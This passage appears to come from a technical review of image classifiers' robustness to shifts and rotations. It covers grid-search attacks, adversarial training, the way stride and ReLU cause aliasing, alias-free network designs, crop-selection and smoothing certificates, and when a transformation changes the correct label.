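They also tested networks trained to withstand small changes to individual pixel values, the usual subject of research on adversarial attacks. This training did not protect against rotations and translations. On MNIST, such a network had 1.2 percent accuracy under the grid search, compared with 26.0 percent for the standard network.

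### Why following the gradient fails

After 200 gradient steps, the CIFAR-10 network still classified 62.7 percent of images correctly and the ImageNet network 63.1 percent. One random transformation lowered accuracy about as much, to 60.9 and 63.4 percent, and trying ten lowered it far more.

A gradient search climbs towards higher loss, which training minimizes, and stops at whichever peak it reaches. Earlier researchers had found that in attacks on individual pixels the peaks tend to be of similar height, so it hardly matters where the search ends. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, and found many low peaks. On MNIST there were fewer, but there were large flat areas where the search had no direction to follow. They suspect that the search often gets stuck on low peaks because it can adjust only three numbers, the angle and two shifts, while a search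 over hundreds of thousands of pixel values can usually find a way past them.

This casts doubt on ManiFool, which also follows gradients, and Engstrom and colleagues say it is unclear how close its answers come to the true minimum. On MNIST, ManiFool came within 1 to 9 percent of the minimum found by exhaustive search. It differs from the failed search in ways that may help: it aims at each rival label separately, adapts its step size, and has no limit on how far it can go. But Kanbak and colleagues ran the exhaustive comparison only on MNIST, so a high ManiFool score on ImageNet may mean that the network is robust or that the search got stuck.

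### Training against the worst of ten

The obvious defence is to train on random shifts and rotations from the allowed set. On MNIST, this raised worst-case accuracy on the grid from 26.0 to 95.8 percent, and it also helped a great deal on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it barely helped and lowered ordinary accuracy by ten percentage points.

Engstrom and colleagues then drew 10 random transformations of every training picture and trained only on the one with the highest loss, which made training take about six times as long. Searching the full grid for the worst transformation would have made it take hundreds of times as long.

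| Training | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unchanged | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| Standard, without random crops | 90.3 | 1.9 | 70.8 | 16.5 |
| Random shifts and rotations | 90.0 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 32.9 |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 52.8 |
| Worst of 10, with voting | 93.4 | 77.3 | 74.9 | 56.5 |

The worst-of-10 network kept its ordinary accuracy and reached 53 percent when each photograph was tested at its worst setting in the ImageNet grid. That is still 23 points below its accuracy on unmodified photographs.

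The last row adds majority voting at test time. The classifier labels several copies of each image, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5 percent, and returns the most frequent label. Voting helps only if the network classifies the copies well. An attacker may already have rotated the image by 30 degrees, so some copies can be rotated by as much as 45. Voting lowered the standard MNIST network's worst-case accuracy from 26.0 to 18.8 percent, and the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unchanged images from 92.6 to 80.4 percent.

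Kanbak and colleagues had also found that training on hard examples improved invariance more than training on random ones. One extra round of training on the transformations ManiFool found raised a CIFAR-10 network's invariance score from 1.13 to 1.78. Training on random transformations of similar size raised it to 1.55, and training on unchanged pictures resulted in a score of 1.10. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 percent. Engstrom and colleagues judge this defence weaker than their own, though the two groups measured success in different units.

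### What the grid test takes for granted

Engstrom and colleagues kept their limits small so that the transformed pictures would still look like the originals, but they did not test this with human viewers. A 30-degree rotation is also much more than the tilt of a carelessly held camera. However, worst-case accuracy only requires that a picture's label stay correct, and a photograph of an otter tilted by 30 degrees still shows an otter.

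There is indirect evidence that MNIST labels stay correct under these transformations. The best defended network classified 98.5 percent of digits correctly at all 775 settings, which would be hard to explain if the transformations had made many digits ambiguous. The same argument doesn't work for ImageNet, where the best network reached 56 percent. Only experiments with human viewers can show how many of the remaining pictures people would also misclassify.

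The black corners and lost content are a separate, long-standing concern. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, a 2019 paper on training against the same 30-degree, 3-pixel set, also fills the gaps with black by default. In 2026, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues still name black borders and loss of the main subject as common problems.

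Engstrom and colleagues' main control is the run on pictures padded with black beforehand, which they call the "black canvas". The percentages classified correctly in the ordinary test and on the canvas were:

| Network | Test | Unchanged | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | ordinary | 92.6 | 66.2 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
| | canvas | 91.8 | 83.4 | 12.4 | 6.6 |
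| CIFAR-10, no random crops | ordinary | 90.3 | 46.1 | 18.3 | 1.9 |
| | canvas | 89.7 | 47.9 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet, standard | ordinary | 76.0 | 60.4 | 45.0 | 31.4 |
| | canvas | 73.6 | 28.0 | 23.8 | 15.4 |

Lost content is therefore not the whole explanation, but its effect in the ordinary test remains unclear because the canvas introduces a larger artefact of its own. The ImageNet network did much worse on the canvas, although less of the picture was lost. This is probably because it was trained with the black frame upright and centred, and the test rotated and shifted that frame. On CIFAR-10, preventing shifts from cutting anything off raised worst-case accuracy from 66 to 83 percent for the network trained with random crops, but only from 46 to 48 percent for the one trained without them. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training rather than from the preserved content,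 presumably because random crops of a padded picture move the whole photograph around the canvas, as the test does.

Their other control, on CIFAR-10, is mirror padding. The standard network did no better in the worst case, with 5.4 percent correct against 8.1 with black filling, so black as such is not what defeats it. (The main results give 2.8 percent for black filling with what appears to be the same network. The paper does not explain the difference, so a gap of a few points here means little.)

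Networks trained on random rotations lose much more when the corners are filled differently. One trained with black corners scored 59.9 percent under the black-filled grid and 40.6 percent under the mirrored one. One trained with mirrored corners scored 41.5 percent under the black-filled grid and 54.0 percent under the mirrored one. These networks evidently learned, in part, what the filled corners look like, and a real photograph taken with a tilted camera has no filled corners.

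### Whole objects and no padding

Kurscheidt and Hein (2022) avoided both problems in *Lost in Translation: Modern Image Classifiers still degrade even under simple Translations*. The study is unrelated to the later one by Shifman and Weiss, despite the similar title. They presented it at *Shift happens*, a workshop on new test collections at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

The study uses ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet pictures with the object outlined pixel by pixel. For each picture, Kurscheidt and Hein search for a shift and rotation that makes the classifier get it wrong. The whole object must stay in view, and every part of the new picture must come from the original photograph, with no black filling. They also zoom where necessary.

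Simple geometry shows why a zoom is hard to avoid. A square window turned by an angle θ fits inside a square photograph of side s only if its own side is at most

s / (cos θ + sin θ)

When a square photograph is rotated by 30 degrees, the largest upright square window that fits inside it is 73 percent as wide as the photograph, so the object appears about 1.4 times as large as it would in a window covering the whole photograph. The standard ImageNet preparation, which takes a 224-pixel window from a 256-pixel picture, allows only about 9 degrees of rotation before the window extends past the picture's edges.

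Accuracy fell consistently across a large set of classifiers. The abstract does not say by how much, so we cannot tell from it how much of the 45-point drop under the ImageNet grid would remain without artefacts. The result does make it very unlikely that artefacts explain the whole drop. The zoom, rather than the rotation, may still be the reason a picture fails after both are applied.

### From searching to proving

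A search that finds no failure usually doesn't prove that none exists, because a failure may lie between the settings it tried. Whole-pixel shifts are an exception because there are only finitely many of them. A tester who runs a classifier on all 1,089 crop windows of a picture knows whether any of them changes the label, though only for that picture.

In 2025, Michaeli and Soudry searched all 169 cyclic shifts of up to six whole pixels in each direction for the worst one. Under this test, the accuracy of the XCiT-Small transformer fell from 82.0 percent to 70.9 percent. A redesigned version, which filters out detail too fine for its internal grids, fell only from 81.8 percent to 81.3 percent, but took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the original.

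The redesigned network's mathematical guarantee covers cyclic shifts and one method of blending pixels for fractional shifts. It does not cover crop shifts, but on those too the redesigned network had the highest worst-case accuracy of the transformers that Michaeli and Soudry compared. A plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy.

Shifman and Weiss offer a guarantee for realistic shifts that works with any existing classifier. Their method scores every possible crop of a picture with a fixed function of the crop's pixels and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. After a one-pixel shift, nearly all the same crops are still available, so the same one usually scores highest and the classifier receives exactly the same input.

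If the window can take 33 positions in each direction and the scores behave like random numbers, a one-pixel sideways shift has about a 6 percent chance of changing the chosen crop. The shift removes one column of positions and adds another, so the two versions together have 34 columns. The choice changes only if the highest score lies in one of the two outer columns, a chance of 2 in 34. Smaller crops allow more positions and so lower this chance, but they leave the classifier less of the picture.

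Rotations form a continuous range, and no grid can check them all. The usual certificate for continuous changes comes from randomized smoothing. The program adds random noise to the pixels of many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label's true share is at least p₁ and the runner-up's at most p₂, then no change to the pixels smaller than

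r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer. This is the formula in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, r is 0.64.

That guarantee does not help against shifts. If a grey-scale picture 224 pixels high has a single vertical edge between black and white, moving it sideways by one pixel changes 224 pixels by 1 each. The size of that change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squares, is about 15.

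Applying the noise to the angle solves this problem. If the program turns each copy by a random angle with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, the same shares give r = 19 degrees. The proof requires that turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 15 give exactly the same result as turning it once by 25. Real pixels don't meet this requirement because every rotation blends them again and cuts off more of the corners, so a valid certificate has to allow for the error. The voting defence of Engstrom and colleagues works on the same principle, without the proof.

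Researchers have applied smoothing to geometric changes. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites one paper on certifying image transformations and another, by Alfarra and colleagues, on certifying deformations. According to the review *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), however, research on defences, including certified ones, deals mainly with limits on how much pixel values may change, and attacks that displace parts of the picture need closer study.

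## Theory of shift invariance: why networks lose it and what can be guaranteed

A network made only of convolutions and a final averaging step would pass every test that shifts an image by whole pixels without cropping its edges. The proof is only a few lines long, but real networks fail because they include a step that violates its assumptions.

### Convolution followed by averaging

A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the picture and records a response at each position. For a single row of pixels p and filter weights w, the response at position x is

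r(x) = sum over j of w(j) × p(x + j)

If the row moves three places to the right, the filter meets the same pixels three places further on, so its responses also move three places and keep the same values. The layer then subtracts a learned threshold from each response and applies an activation function, often a ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. Both steps treat every position alike, so the output moves three places too. The same holds for any number of such layers in sequence.

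At the end, many networks average each list of responses over all positions, a step known as global average pooling. Rearranging the responses does not change their average, so a network that computes its label from these averages alone will give the same label.

This argument doesn't depend on training, so it holds for any pattern. Azulay and Weiss confirmed it with a small CIFAR-10 network that had only such layers. The network was fully invariant to shifts, even on images shrunk to a size not used in training and pasted on a black background.

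### What stride does

Most networks also use stride, which means that a layer keeps only every second or fourth response. Stride lets later filters cover a larger part of the picture and saves computation. Zhang estimates that without stride, the last block of a VGG network would need 256 times as much computation.

An example from Zhang shows how max-pooling, a common way to shrink a map, can break shift invariance. The signal is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and wraps around at the end. Max-pooling here takes the larger value of each neighbouring pair, moving two places at a time, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal shifts by one place, the pairs change and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The average rises from 0.5 to 1, so the final averaging step no longer removes the effect of the shift.

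A layer with a stride of 2 keeps the same values when its input shifts by two places, because the kept positions line up with them again. Each further stride-2 layer doubles the shift needed for this. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, the strides multiply to about 60, so only one shift in 60 × 60 = 3,600 leaves the output exactly unchanged. They also trained separate classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5 percent of the time for classifiers on early layers, and more often for those on deeper layers.

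### The sampling condition

Stride does no harm if the responses vary smoothly enough. The condition is the sampling theorem of signal processing: the kept values preserve all the information in a signal only if there are more than two of them for every cycle of its fastest pattern. With a stride of s pixels and a fastest pattern of f cycles per pixel, this means

1/s > 2f, or f < 1/(2s)

To avoid aliasing at a stride of 2, the finest pattern must take more than four pixels to repeat. Aliasing turns detail too fine for the sampling into a false coarse pattern, which depends on the position of the input. For example, black and white vertical stripes one pixel wide repeat every two pixels, so they alias. Keeping every second column gives solid black, and after a one-pixel shift it gives solid white.

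If the condition holds, the missing responses can be rebuilt from the kept ones. With x₁, x₂, … as the kept positions and B as a fixed interpolation curve,

r(x) = sum over i of B(x − xᵢ) × r(xᵢ)

Adding this up over every position x gives

sum over all x of r(x) = K × sum over i of r(xᵢ)

where K is the sum of the curve's values. The left side does not change when the picture moves, as the earlier argument showed, so the sum over the kept positions does not change either. Individual kept values may still rise and fall, but their average is steady.

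### Seven numbers and a ReLU

The textbook remedy is to blur a signal before sampling it, which removes fine detail. Azulay and Weiss use a seven-number example to show why this is not enough in a neural network. They start with a single 1 among zeros and a copy shifted one place to the left. They blur both by spreading each value over five places with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, then keep every second number.

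| Step | Original | Its sum | Shifted copy | Its sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Blur | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| Keep every second | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| ReLU with threshold 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The sums are 8 because the first, third and fifth of the five weights add up to 8, and so do the second and fourth. Each original value therefore contributes 8 times its size to the sum, whichever half of the positions the stride keeps.

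The ReLU then makes the sums differ, because one sampled value of the shifted copy exceeds the threshold of 5 and none of the original's do. The paper's table gives the final sums as 0 and 6, which is what results if values above the threshold pass through unchanged. A ReLU that subtracts the threshold gives 0 and 1. In either case, the two images may get different labels.

Even an ideal filter, which removes everything above the frequency limit and leaves the rest untouched, does not solve the problem. If it replaces the five weights in the example, sampling turns the first signal into a single 1 among zeros and the second into two values of 0.64 with smaller positive and negative values on either side. Both sets of samples add up to 1, but a ReLU with threshold 0.7 leaves 0.3 of the first and nothing of the second.

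In a network without ReLUs, one strong blur of the input would be enough to prevent aliasing during downsampling, because convolutions cannot create new frequencies. A ReLU cuts the signal off at zero, which creates sharp corners that contain high frequencies, so aliasing can occur even after the input is blurred.

### Why random crops do not repair it

Networks could still learn smooth filters from examples. Random cropping during training makes a picture and its one-pixel shift equally likely to appear, both with the same label. On CIFAR-10, Zhang found that training a VGG network on shifted pictures raised its consistency under cyclic shifts from 88.1 to 96.6 percent.

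Training rewards only correct labels on the training pictures, so a network can succeed by becoming shift-invariant for those pictures and others like them, without becoming shift-invariant in general. ImageNet makes this easy because its photographs are so alike in composition. Azulay and Weiss plotted the position and spacing of the eyes in its pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all were centred close-ups of the dog's face.

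They then tested whether a network's label is more stable for pictures that resemble the training pictures. For each test picture they found the ten most similar training pictures, as judged by ResNet-50's internal representation, and used the similarity to measure how typical the picture was. They shifted the crop window by one pixel, as in ordinary training. The label almost never changed for the most typical pictures but changed close to 30 percent of the time for the least typical, and the curve was much the same for three different networks. Smaller photographs also changed label more often. Those pasted on a background at nearly the full input size changed about 10 percent of the time, and those shrunk to about 100 pixels changed about 30 percent of the time.

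Unfamiliar pictures are also harder to classify, and a network's prediction flips easily when two labels have nearly equal scores. Azulay and Weiss found that confidence also predicts flips, though less well than similarity does. Difficulty may therefore explain part of the curve.

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, which cut every network's accuracy from about 94 percent to between 45 and 48 percent. Consistency under cyclic shifts fell from 97.8 to 84.9 percent for a network trained on randomly shifted images. It stayed at 100 percent for a network whose design guarantees invariance, because that design prevents these shifts from changing the prediction even on hard images. That network was still wrong just as often as the others.

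Zhang reports a similar lack of incentive for shift invariance inside the network. When he let training adjust his blur filters instead of keeping them fixed, CIFAR-10 accuracy held but consistency fell from 98.4 to 97.3 percent.

### Patches

Vision transformers have the same weakness because they divide the image into a fixed grid of square patches. Michaeli and Soudry point out that turning each patch into a list of numbers is the same calculation as a convolution whose stride equals the patch width, often 16 pixels. At that width, at best one shift in 256 moves the image by whole patches and leaves the contents of each intact. Even those shifts can change the output of a standard transformer, because it adds a code for each patch's position in the grid. Codes that record only the distance between patches remove this problem, but not the effect of the stride.

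### Blurring, or choosing which values to keep

Blurring before stride was long out of favour because networks that shrank their maps by averaging, a crude blur, scored worse than those with max-pooling. Zhang combined blurring with max-pooling. Max-pooling amounts to taking the maximum at every position and then keeping every second result, so a blur can go between the two steps. In the earlier example, adding a blur with the weights 1, 2, 1 (divided by 4) changes the outputs from 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1 to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which have the same average. For convolutions with stride, the blur goes after the ReLU and just before the stride.

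Adding the blur increases the running time of a VGG network by at most 12 percent. It also helps with movements other than shifts. On ImageNet-P, whose frames move a little at a time, the blur reduced how often a ResNet-50 changed its label between neighbouring frames from 4.9 to 3.8 percent under translation, from 6.8 to 5.7 percent under rotation and from 11.3 to 9.5 percent under rescaling. That makes sense because a small rotation shifts each part of the picture by a small amount.

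But the ReLU problem remains. Azulay and Weiss tested the networks with blurring on small pasted photographs and found that a one-pixel shift still changed about 15 percent of the predicted labels.

Chaman and Dokmanić left the fine detail alone and changed how the network chooses which positions to keep. With a stride of 2 in both directions, there are four possible grids of positions, and ordinary networks always keep the same one. A shift swaps the grids around. Their layer, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps the grid with the largest sum of squares. In the example, one choice of positions gives 0, 1, 0, 1 with a sum of squares of 2, and the other gives 1, 1, 1, 1 with a sum of 4, so the layer picks 1, 1, 1, 1 before and after the shift. The kept values are identical up to their position, so the ReLU's outputs are too, and the network is invariant even before training. The one exception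 is when two grids tie for the largest sum, and in one version with extra blurring, ten of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures had two grids with equal sums. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* replaces the fixed rule with a learned one.

This method fails for shifts by a fraction of a pixel because they produce new values instead of rearranging the old ones. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, added the method to a ConvNeXt and searched a grid of fractional shifts of up to one pixel for the worst one. Accuracy fell to 76.3 percent, slightly below the unmodified network's 77.8 percent.

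### Removing aliasing altogether

To cover fractional shifts, Michaeli and colleagues returned to blurring and dealt with the activation function itself. A ReLU, or its smoother relative GELU, creates frequencies without any upper limit, so no finite sampling rate can hold them all. Squaring a signal only doubles its highest frequency. They therefore replaced GELU with a quadratic function,

a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²

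and learned the three coefficients from data. Before applying it, the network resamples the signal more finely. A factor of 1.5 is enough in theory. Some of the doubled frequencies still fold back, but they land above the original limit, where an ideal filter removes them before the network returns to the original sampling.

The quadratic needs this extra room. Chaman and Dokmanić state a theorem that, after an ideal blur, raising the values to any whole-number power keeps the two sums equal. In the ideal-filter example above, this is true for squares (both sums are 1) but false for cubes (1 and 0.5), so the theorem seems to need a further condition. Even for squares, equal sums are not enough to protect later layers, which need the whole signal to move correctly.

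Michaeli and colleagues also changed the network's normalisation to use one scale for the whole layer instead of a separate scale for each position. They attribute most of the lost accuracy to this change. Training took 418 hours instead of 84, and classifying an image took more than six times as long.

The Alias-Free ViT of Michaeli and Soudry applies the same principles to the XCiT transformer. It shrinks the picture in several small steps, each with its own blur, and drops the position codes. It keeps XCiT's attention, which compares channels (the separate feature maps) instead of patches. Each comparison multiplies two maps position by position and sums the products, so the result stays the same if both maps shift together. A quadratic activation reduced accuracy too much here, so Michaeli and Soudry kept GELU and accepted a little remaining aliasing.

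Two papers from 2026 change the pooling steps. In one, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues built global averaging into VGG-16, which cut the number of trainable weights from 5.2 million to 82,000 but left the stride in place. They showed the remaining sensitivity to shifts in a small experiment on MNIST, where accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling size and dipped in between.

Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, replace stride with a layer that finds the largest value in a feature map and centres a set of smooth, bell-shaped and wavy curves on it. The layer computes how strongly the map matches each curve and builds a smaller map from the results. When the picture shifts cyclically, the largest value moves with it, so the matches stay the same. The proof requires a single largest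 value, because if two positions tie, the choice between them can depend on where they lie.

### What the remedies achieve

The table gives accuracy on unshifted pictures and consistency, both in percent, before and after each change. In the VGG-16 row, accuracy is instead averaged over all the shifts tested. The last row instead gives the improvement in accuracy over ordinary networks that Singh and colleagues report.

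| Remedy | Network and pictures | Accuracy | Consistency | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (Zhang) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.2 → 77.0 | 89.2 → 91.3 | crop |
| Blur (Zhang) | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.7 → 71.4 | 85.1 → 88.3 | crop |
| Choice of grid (Chaman and Dokmanić) | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 64.9 → 67.1 | 80.4 → 100 | cyclic |
| Choice of grid (Chaman and Dokmanić) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.6 → 93.9 | 90.8 → 95.1 | crop, after black padding |
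| Alias-free convolutional network (Michaeli and colleagues) | ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 82.1 → 81.0 | 94.8 → 100 | cyclic, whole pixels |
| Alias-free convolutional network (Michaeli and colleagues) | ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 82.1 → 81.0 | 92.0 → 100 | cyclic, half pixels |
| Alias-Free ViT (Michaeli and Soudry) | XCiT-Small, ImageNet | 82.0 → 81.8 | 91.4 → 99.5 | cyclic |
| Global averaging (Alabau-Bosque and colleagues) | VGG-16, 160 ImageNet classes | 64 → 66.4 | not measured | cyclic in effect |
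| Centred curves (Singh and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, rotated MNIST | higher | 100 | cyclic |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other. The two ResNet-18 baselines on ImageNet differ by almost five points in accuracy because Chaman and Dokmanić trained without shifted images and with filters that wrap around the image edges. Blurring and grid selection raised both accuracy and consistency, but the alias-free ConvNeXt lost about a point of accuracy.

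All the 100 percent consistency figures in the table are for cyclic shifts. Under crop shifts, new pixels enter at the edge, and Chaman and Dokmanić explain that each layer spreads the difference further into the image, so invariance can fail even without stride. In their crop test on CIFAR-10, grid selection alone reached 95.12 percent consistency and the strongest blur alone reached 95.13, so the mathematical guarantee gave no advantage over blurring. Combining the two methods gave 96.25 percent.

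Michaeli and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for crop shifts because content is lost. They note that cyclic shifts are realistic in some cases, such as when an object moves across a uniform background, as in some medical images, or when a 360-degree camera turns sideways.

Much of the benefit does carry over to crop shifts, however. Shifman and Weiss included the alias-free ConvNeXt in their crop-shift test. At least one one-pixel shift changed the label on 2.7 percent of pictures, compared with 10.2 percent for an ordinary ConvNeXt of the same size and 6.6 percent for DINOv2. It was less accurate than the ordinary ConvNeXt on this sample, at 74.9 percent against 78.3. (Their table of cyclic results lists the alias-free network's accuracy as 82.11 percent. Its own paper gives 81.04, and 82.11 belongs to the ConvNeXt with grid selection.)

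Shift invariance that is built into a network also holds on degraded images. Michaeli and colleagues tested fractional cyclic shifts on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. At the highest level of damage, the worst shift reduced one comparison network's accuracy by as much as 23 percent. The shifts did not reduce the alias-free network's accuracy, however damaged the photographs were.

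### Choosing the crop, with a bound

Shifman and Weiss's crop-selection method passes only an image's highest-scoring crop to the classifier, and it has a bound that holds for realistic shifts.

The score only has to be the same every time for the same crop, so it need not indicate where the object is. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers and takes the remainder after a division, which makes the score almost arbitrary. The proof also assumes that the highest score is equally likely to fall at any position.

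Take a picture 224 pixels wide and crops 140 pixels wide. A crop can start at 224 − 140 + 1 = 85 positions along each axis. Now let an adversary shift the picture by up to one pixel in any direction:

1. Across all the shifted versions, the possible positions extend one further at each end, which makes 87 per axis.
2. Some positions drop out of one version or another. Those present in every version number 85 − 2 = 83 per axis.
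3. If the highest score among all 87 × 87 crops lies in the shared 83 × 83, every version selects that same crop, and the network receives identical input.
4. The chance of this is (83/87)² = 6,889/7,569, or 0.91.

For a picture of width n, crops of width k and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the share of pictures whose output no shift can change is at least

((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

A single random shift gives only two versions to compare, so the bound on consistency is higher. For a one-pixel diagonal shift, the bound is (84/86)², or 0.954.

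Shifman and Weiss measured the method on DINOv2 with the random-pattern score. The figures are the percentages of pictures whose output survived every crop shift up to the given size:

| | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed by the bound | 91.0 | 75.4 | 62.3 | 42.3 |
| Same label, DINOv2 alone | 93.5 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 84.2 |
| Same label, with crop selection | 98.7 | 96.2 | 94.0 | 89.9 |
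| Same nearest picture, DINOv2 alone | 62.4 | 40.7 | 32.7 | 26.9 |
| Same nearest picture, with crop selection | 94.7 | 85.0 | 76.2 | 61.5 |

Accuracy fell from 84.1 to 82.7 percent, a small drop given that each crop shows only 39 percent of the picture's area. The results exceed the bound because two different crops often lead to the same answer. For labels, the bound guarantees less stability than DINOv2 already has on its own at every shift size. The bound is far more useful for the model's internal representation of the picture, which is much less stable than the label.

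The bound is also an average over pictures, so it does not guarantee anything about a particular photograph. If a photograph's best crop lies near the edge of the allowed range, a one-pixel shift can still change which crop is chosen. The assumption about scores can only be approximate, because a fixed function cannot spread its highest scores evenly for every possible picture. Someone who knew the function could construct pictures that defeat it.

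If the crops may wrap around the edges, a cyclic shift leaves the full set of crops unchanged, so the method always picks the same one. With this method and no retraining, DINOv2 has 100 percent consistency for whole-pixel cyclic shifts and an accuracy of 83.9 percent. No accurate classifier can be fully consistent for crop shifts of every size, because a long enough series of them replaces the whole scene, and with it the right answer.

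## Theory of the label: when a shift or rotation changes the right answer

If shifting the crop replaces the whole scene, a change in the classifier's answer is not an error. Smaller shifts and rotations can also change what a picture shows, so every invariance test needs a rule for deciding the right answer after the image is transformed.

### Two standards for the right answer

Let y(x) be the label that a careful viewer would give to picture x, going only by what the picture shows. If nothing on the list of labels fits, the value is "none". A transformation T is label-preserving for x if

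y(T(x)) = y(x)

A set of transformations is label-preserving for a collection of pictures if every transformation in the set leaves the correct label of every picture in the collection unchanged.

When a shift, rotation or crop T is applied to a picture x, a tester can score the classifier's answer against y(x), the label of the source picture, or y(T(x)), the label a viewer would give the transformed picture. The two scores agree whenever T is label-preserving. For a 6 turned upside down, the source label is 6 and the viewer's label is 9. Trimming the left side of an 8 can leave a 3, and cropping the otter out of a photo can leave a picture of a riverbank whose source label is still "otter".

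Testers mostly use the source label because the dataset already supplies it. To get the viewer's label, someone has to look at every transformed picture, and the grid search by Engstrom and colleagues produces 775 per photograph.

Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, use a weaker condition than label preservation. A picture's orbit is the set of all versions of it that the transformations can produce. A collection of labeled pictures counts as invariant if each orbit can have a single label that agrees with the labels of all the naturally occurring pictures in it. This condition can hold even when a viewer would disagree with the label. For example, *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) describes a model trained to ignore quarter-turns on MNIST digits, with all the 9s left out because a turned 6 looks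 like one. Without the 9s, labeling an upside-down 6 as "6" contradicts nothing in the data, though a viewer would still read it as a 9.

Shao and colleagues also separate rules that are right on every version of a picture from rules that are right only on versions that occur naturally. A rule of the second kind might recognise cars that are upright or slightly tilted but fail on upside-down ones. If the learner has no better rule available, training on rotated copies can lower its accuracy, because it gives up correct answers on upright cars to gain some on upside-down cars, which never occur naturally. They prove that in this situation no learning method can be optimal unless it distinguishes the original pictures from the transformed copies. Their theory covers tasks with two labels. It may help explain why random rotations lowered the ordinary accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet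 network by ten points, but nobody has shown that this was the cause.

### Sliding from a cat to a dog

No useful classifier can be invariant to every crop shift, and we can prove this using only shifts of one column. Suppose a classifier f takes pictures 224 columns wide and never changes its answer when the crop window moves one column to the right. Let A be any picture of a cat and B any picture of a dog.

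1. Put A and B side by side, which gives a strip 448 columns wide.
2. A window over the first 224 columns contains exactly A, and a window over the last 224 contains exactly B.
3. The window gets from A to B in 224 moves. Each move drops one column on the left and takes in one on the right.
4. By assumption no move changes the answer, so f(A) = f(B).

The proof holds whatever A and B show, so f must give every picture the same label. On ImageNet, such a classifier would be right on about one picture in a thousand.

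The argument also works for an ordinary photograph without a seam. If a crop window slides across a wide photograph of a living room, from a cat at the left end to a dog at the right, a classifier that is right at both ends must change its answer at least once. Somewhere in between, the window holds the back half of the cat, or only carpet, and a viewer would change their answer too.

The proof requires only one label change in 224 moves, or less than half a percent, so it doesn't justify the flip rates measured on photographs. In Shifman and Weiss's test, ResNet-50 changed its label on 5.5 percent of random one-pixel shifts. The labelled object also stayed in view throughout that test, so the window never reached the dog. A classifier could score 100 percent on such a sample without being useless.

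The argument does not apply to cyclic shifts because they bring nothing new into the picture. A picture 224 columns wide has at most 224 horizontally shifted versions, and the next shift returns it to the start. These versions form a closed ring that includes the cat but not the dog, so a classifier can give every picture in the ring the same label. This is why the redesigned networks of the previous section can be both accurate and fully consistent under cyclic shifts. The right label can still change within a ring, for example when the task is to read words and a cyclic shift by half the width turns "no" into "on".

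A 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks very much like a 9. A classifier that tells the two apart must change its answer somewhere in that half-turn, perhaps within a single degree.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic

Some networks are invariant to rotations by design, in the same way that the redesigned convolutional networks are invariant to cyclic shifts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, classify how such a built-in symmetry can fit or clash with a task. Let p(x) be the probability that picture x occurs in the data, and take a picture with p(x) > 0 and a transformation g. Three cases are possible:

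| Name | Does the transformed picture occur? | Does it have the same label? | Example under a half-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes, p(gx) > 0 | yes, y(gx) = y(x) | 0 |
| Incorrect | yes, p(gx) > 0 | no, y(gx) ≠ y(x) | 6 |
| Extrinsic | no, p(gx) = 0 | the data cannot tell | 4 |

The terms come from an earlier paper, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), which applied them to whole tasks. Wang and colleagues apply them to each pair of picture and transformation, so one task can contain all three in different proportions, as digit recognition does.

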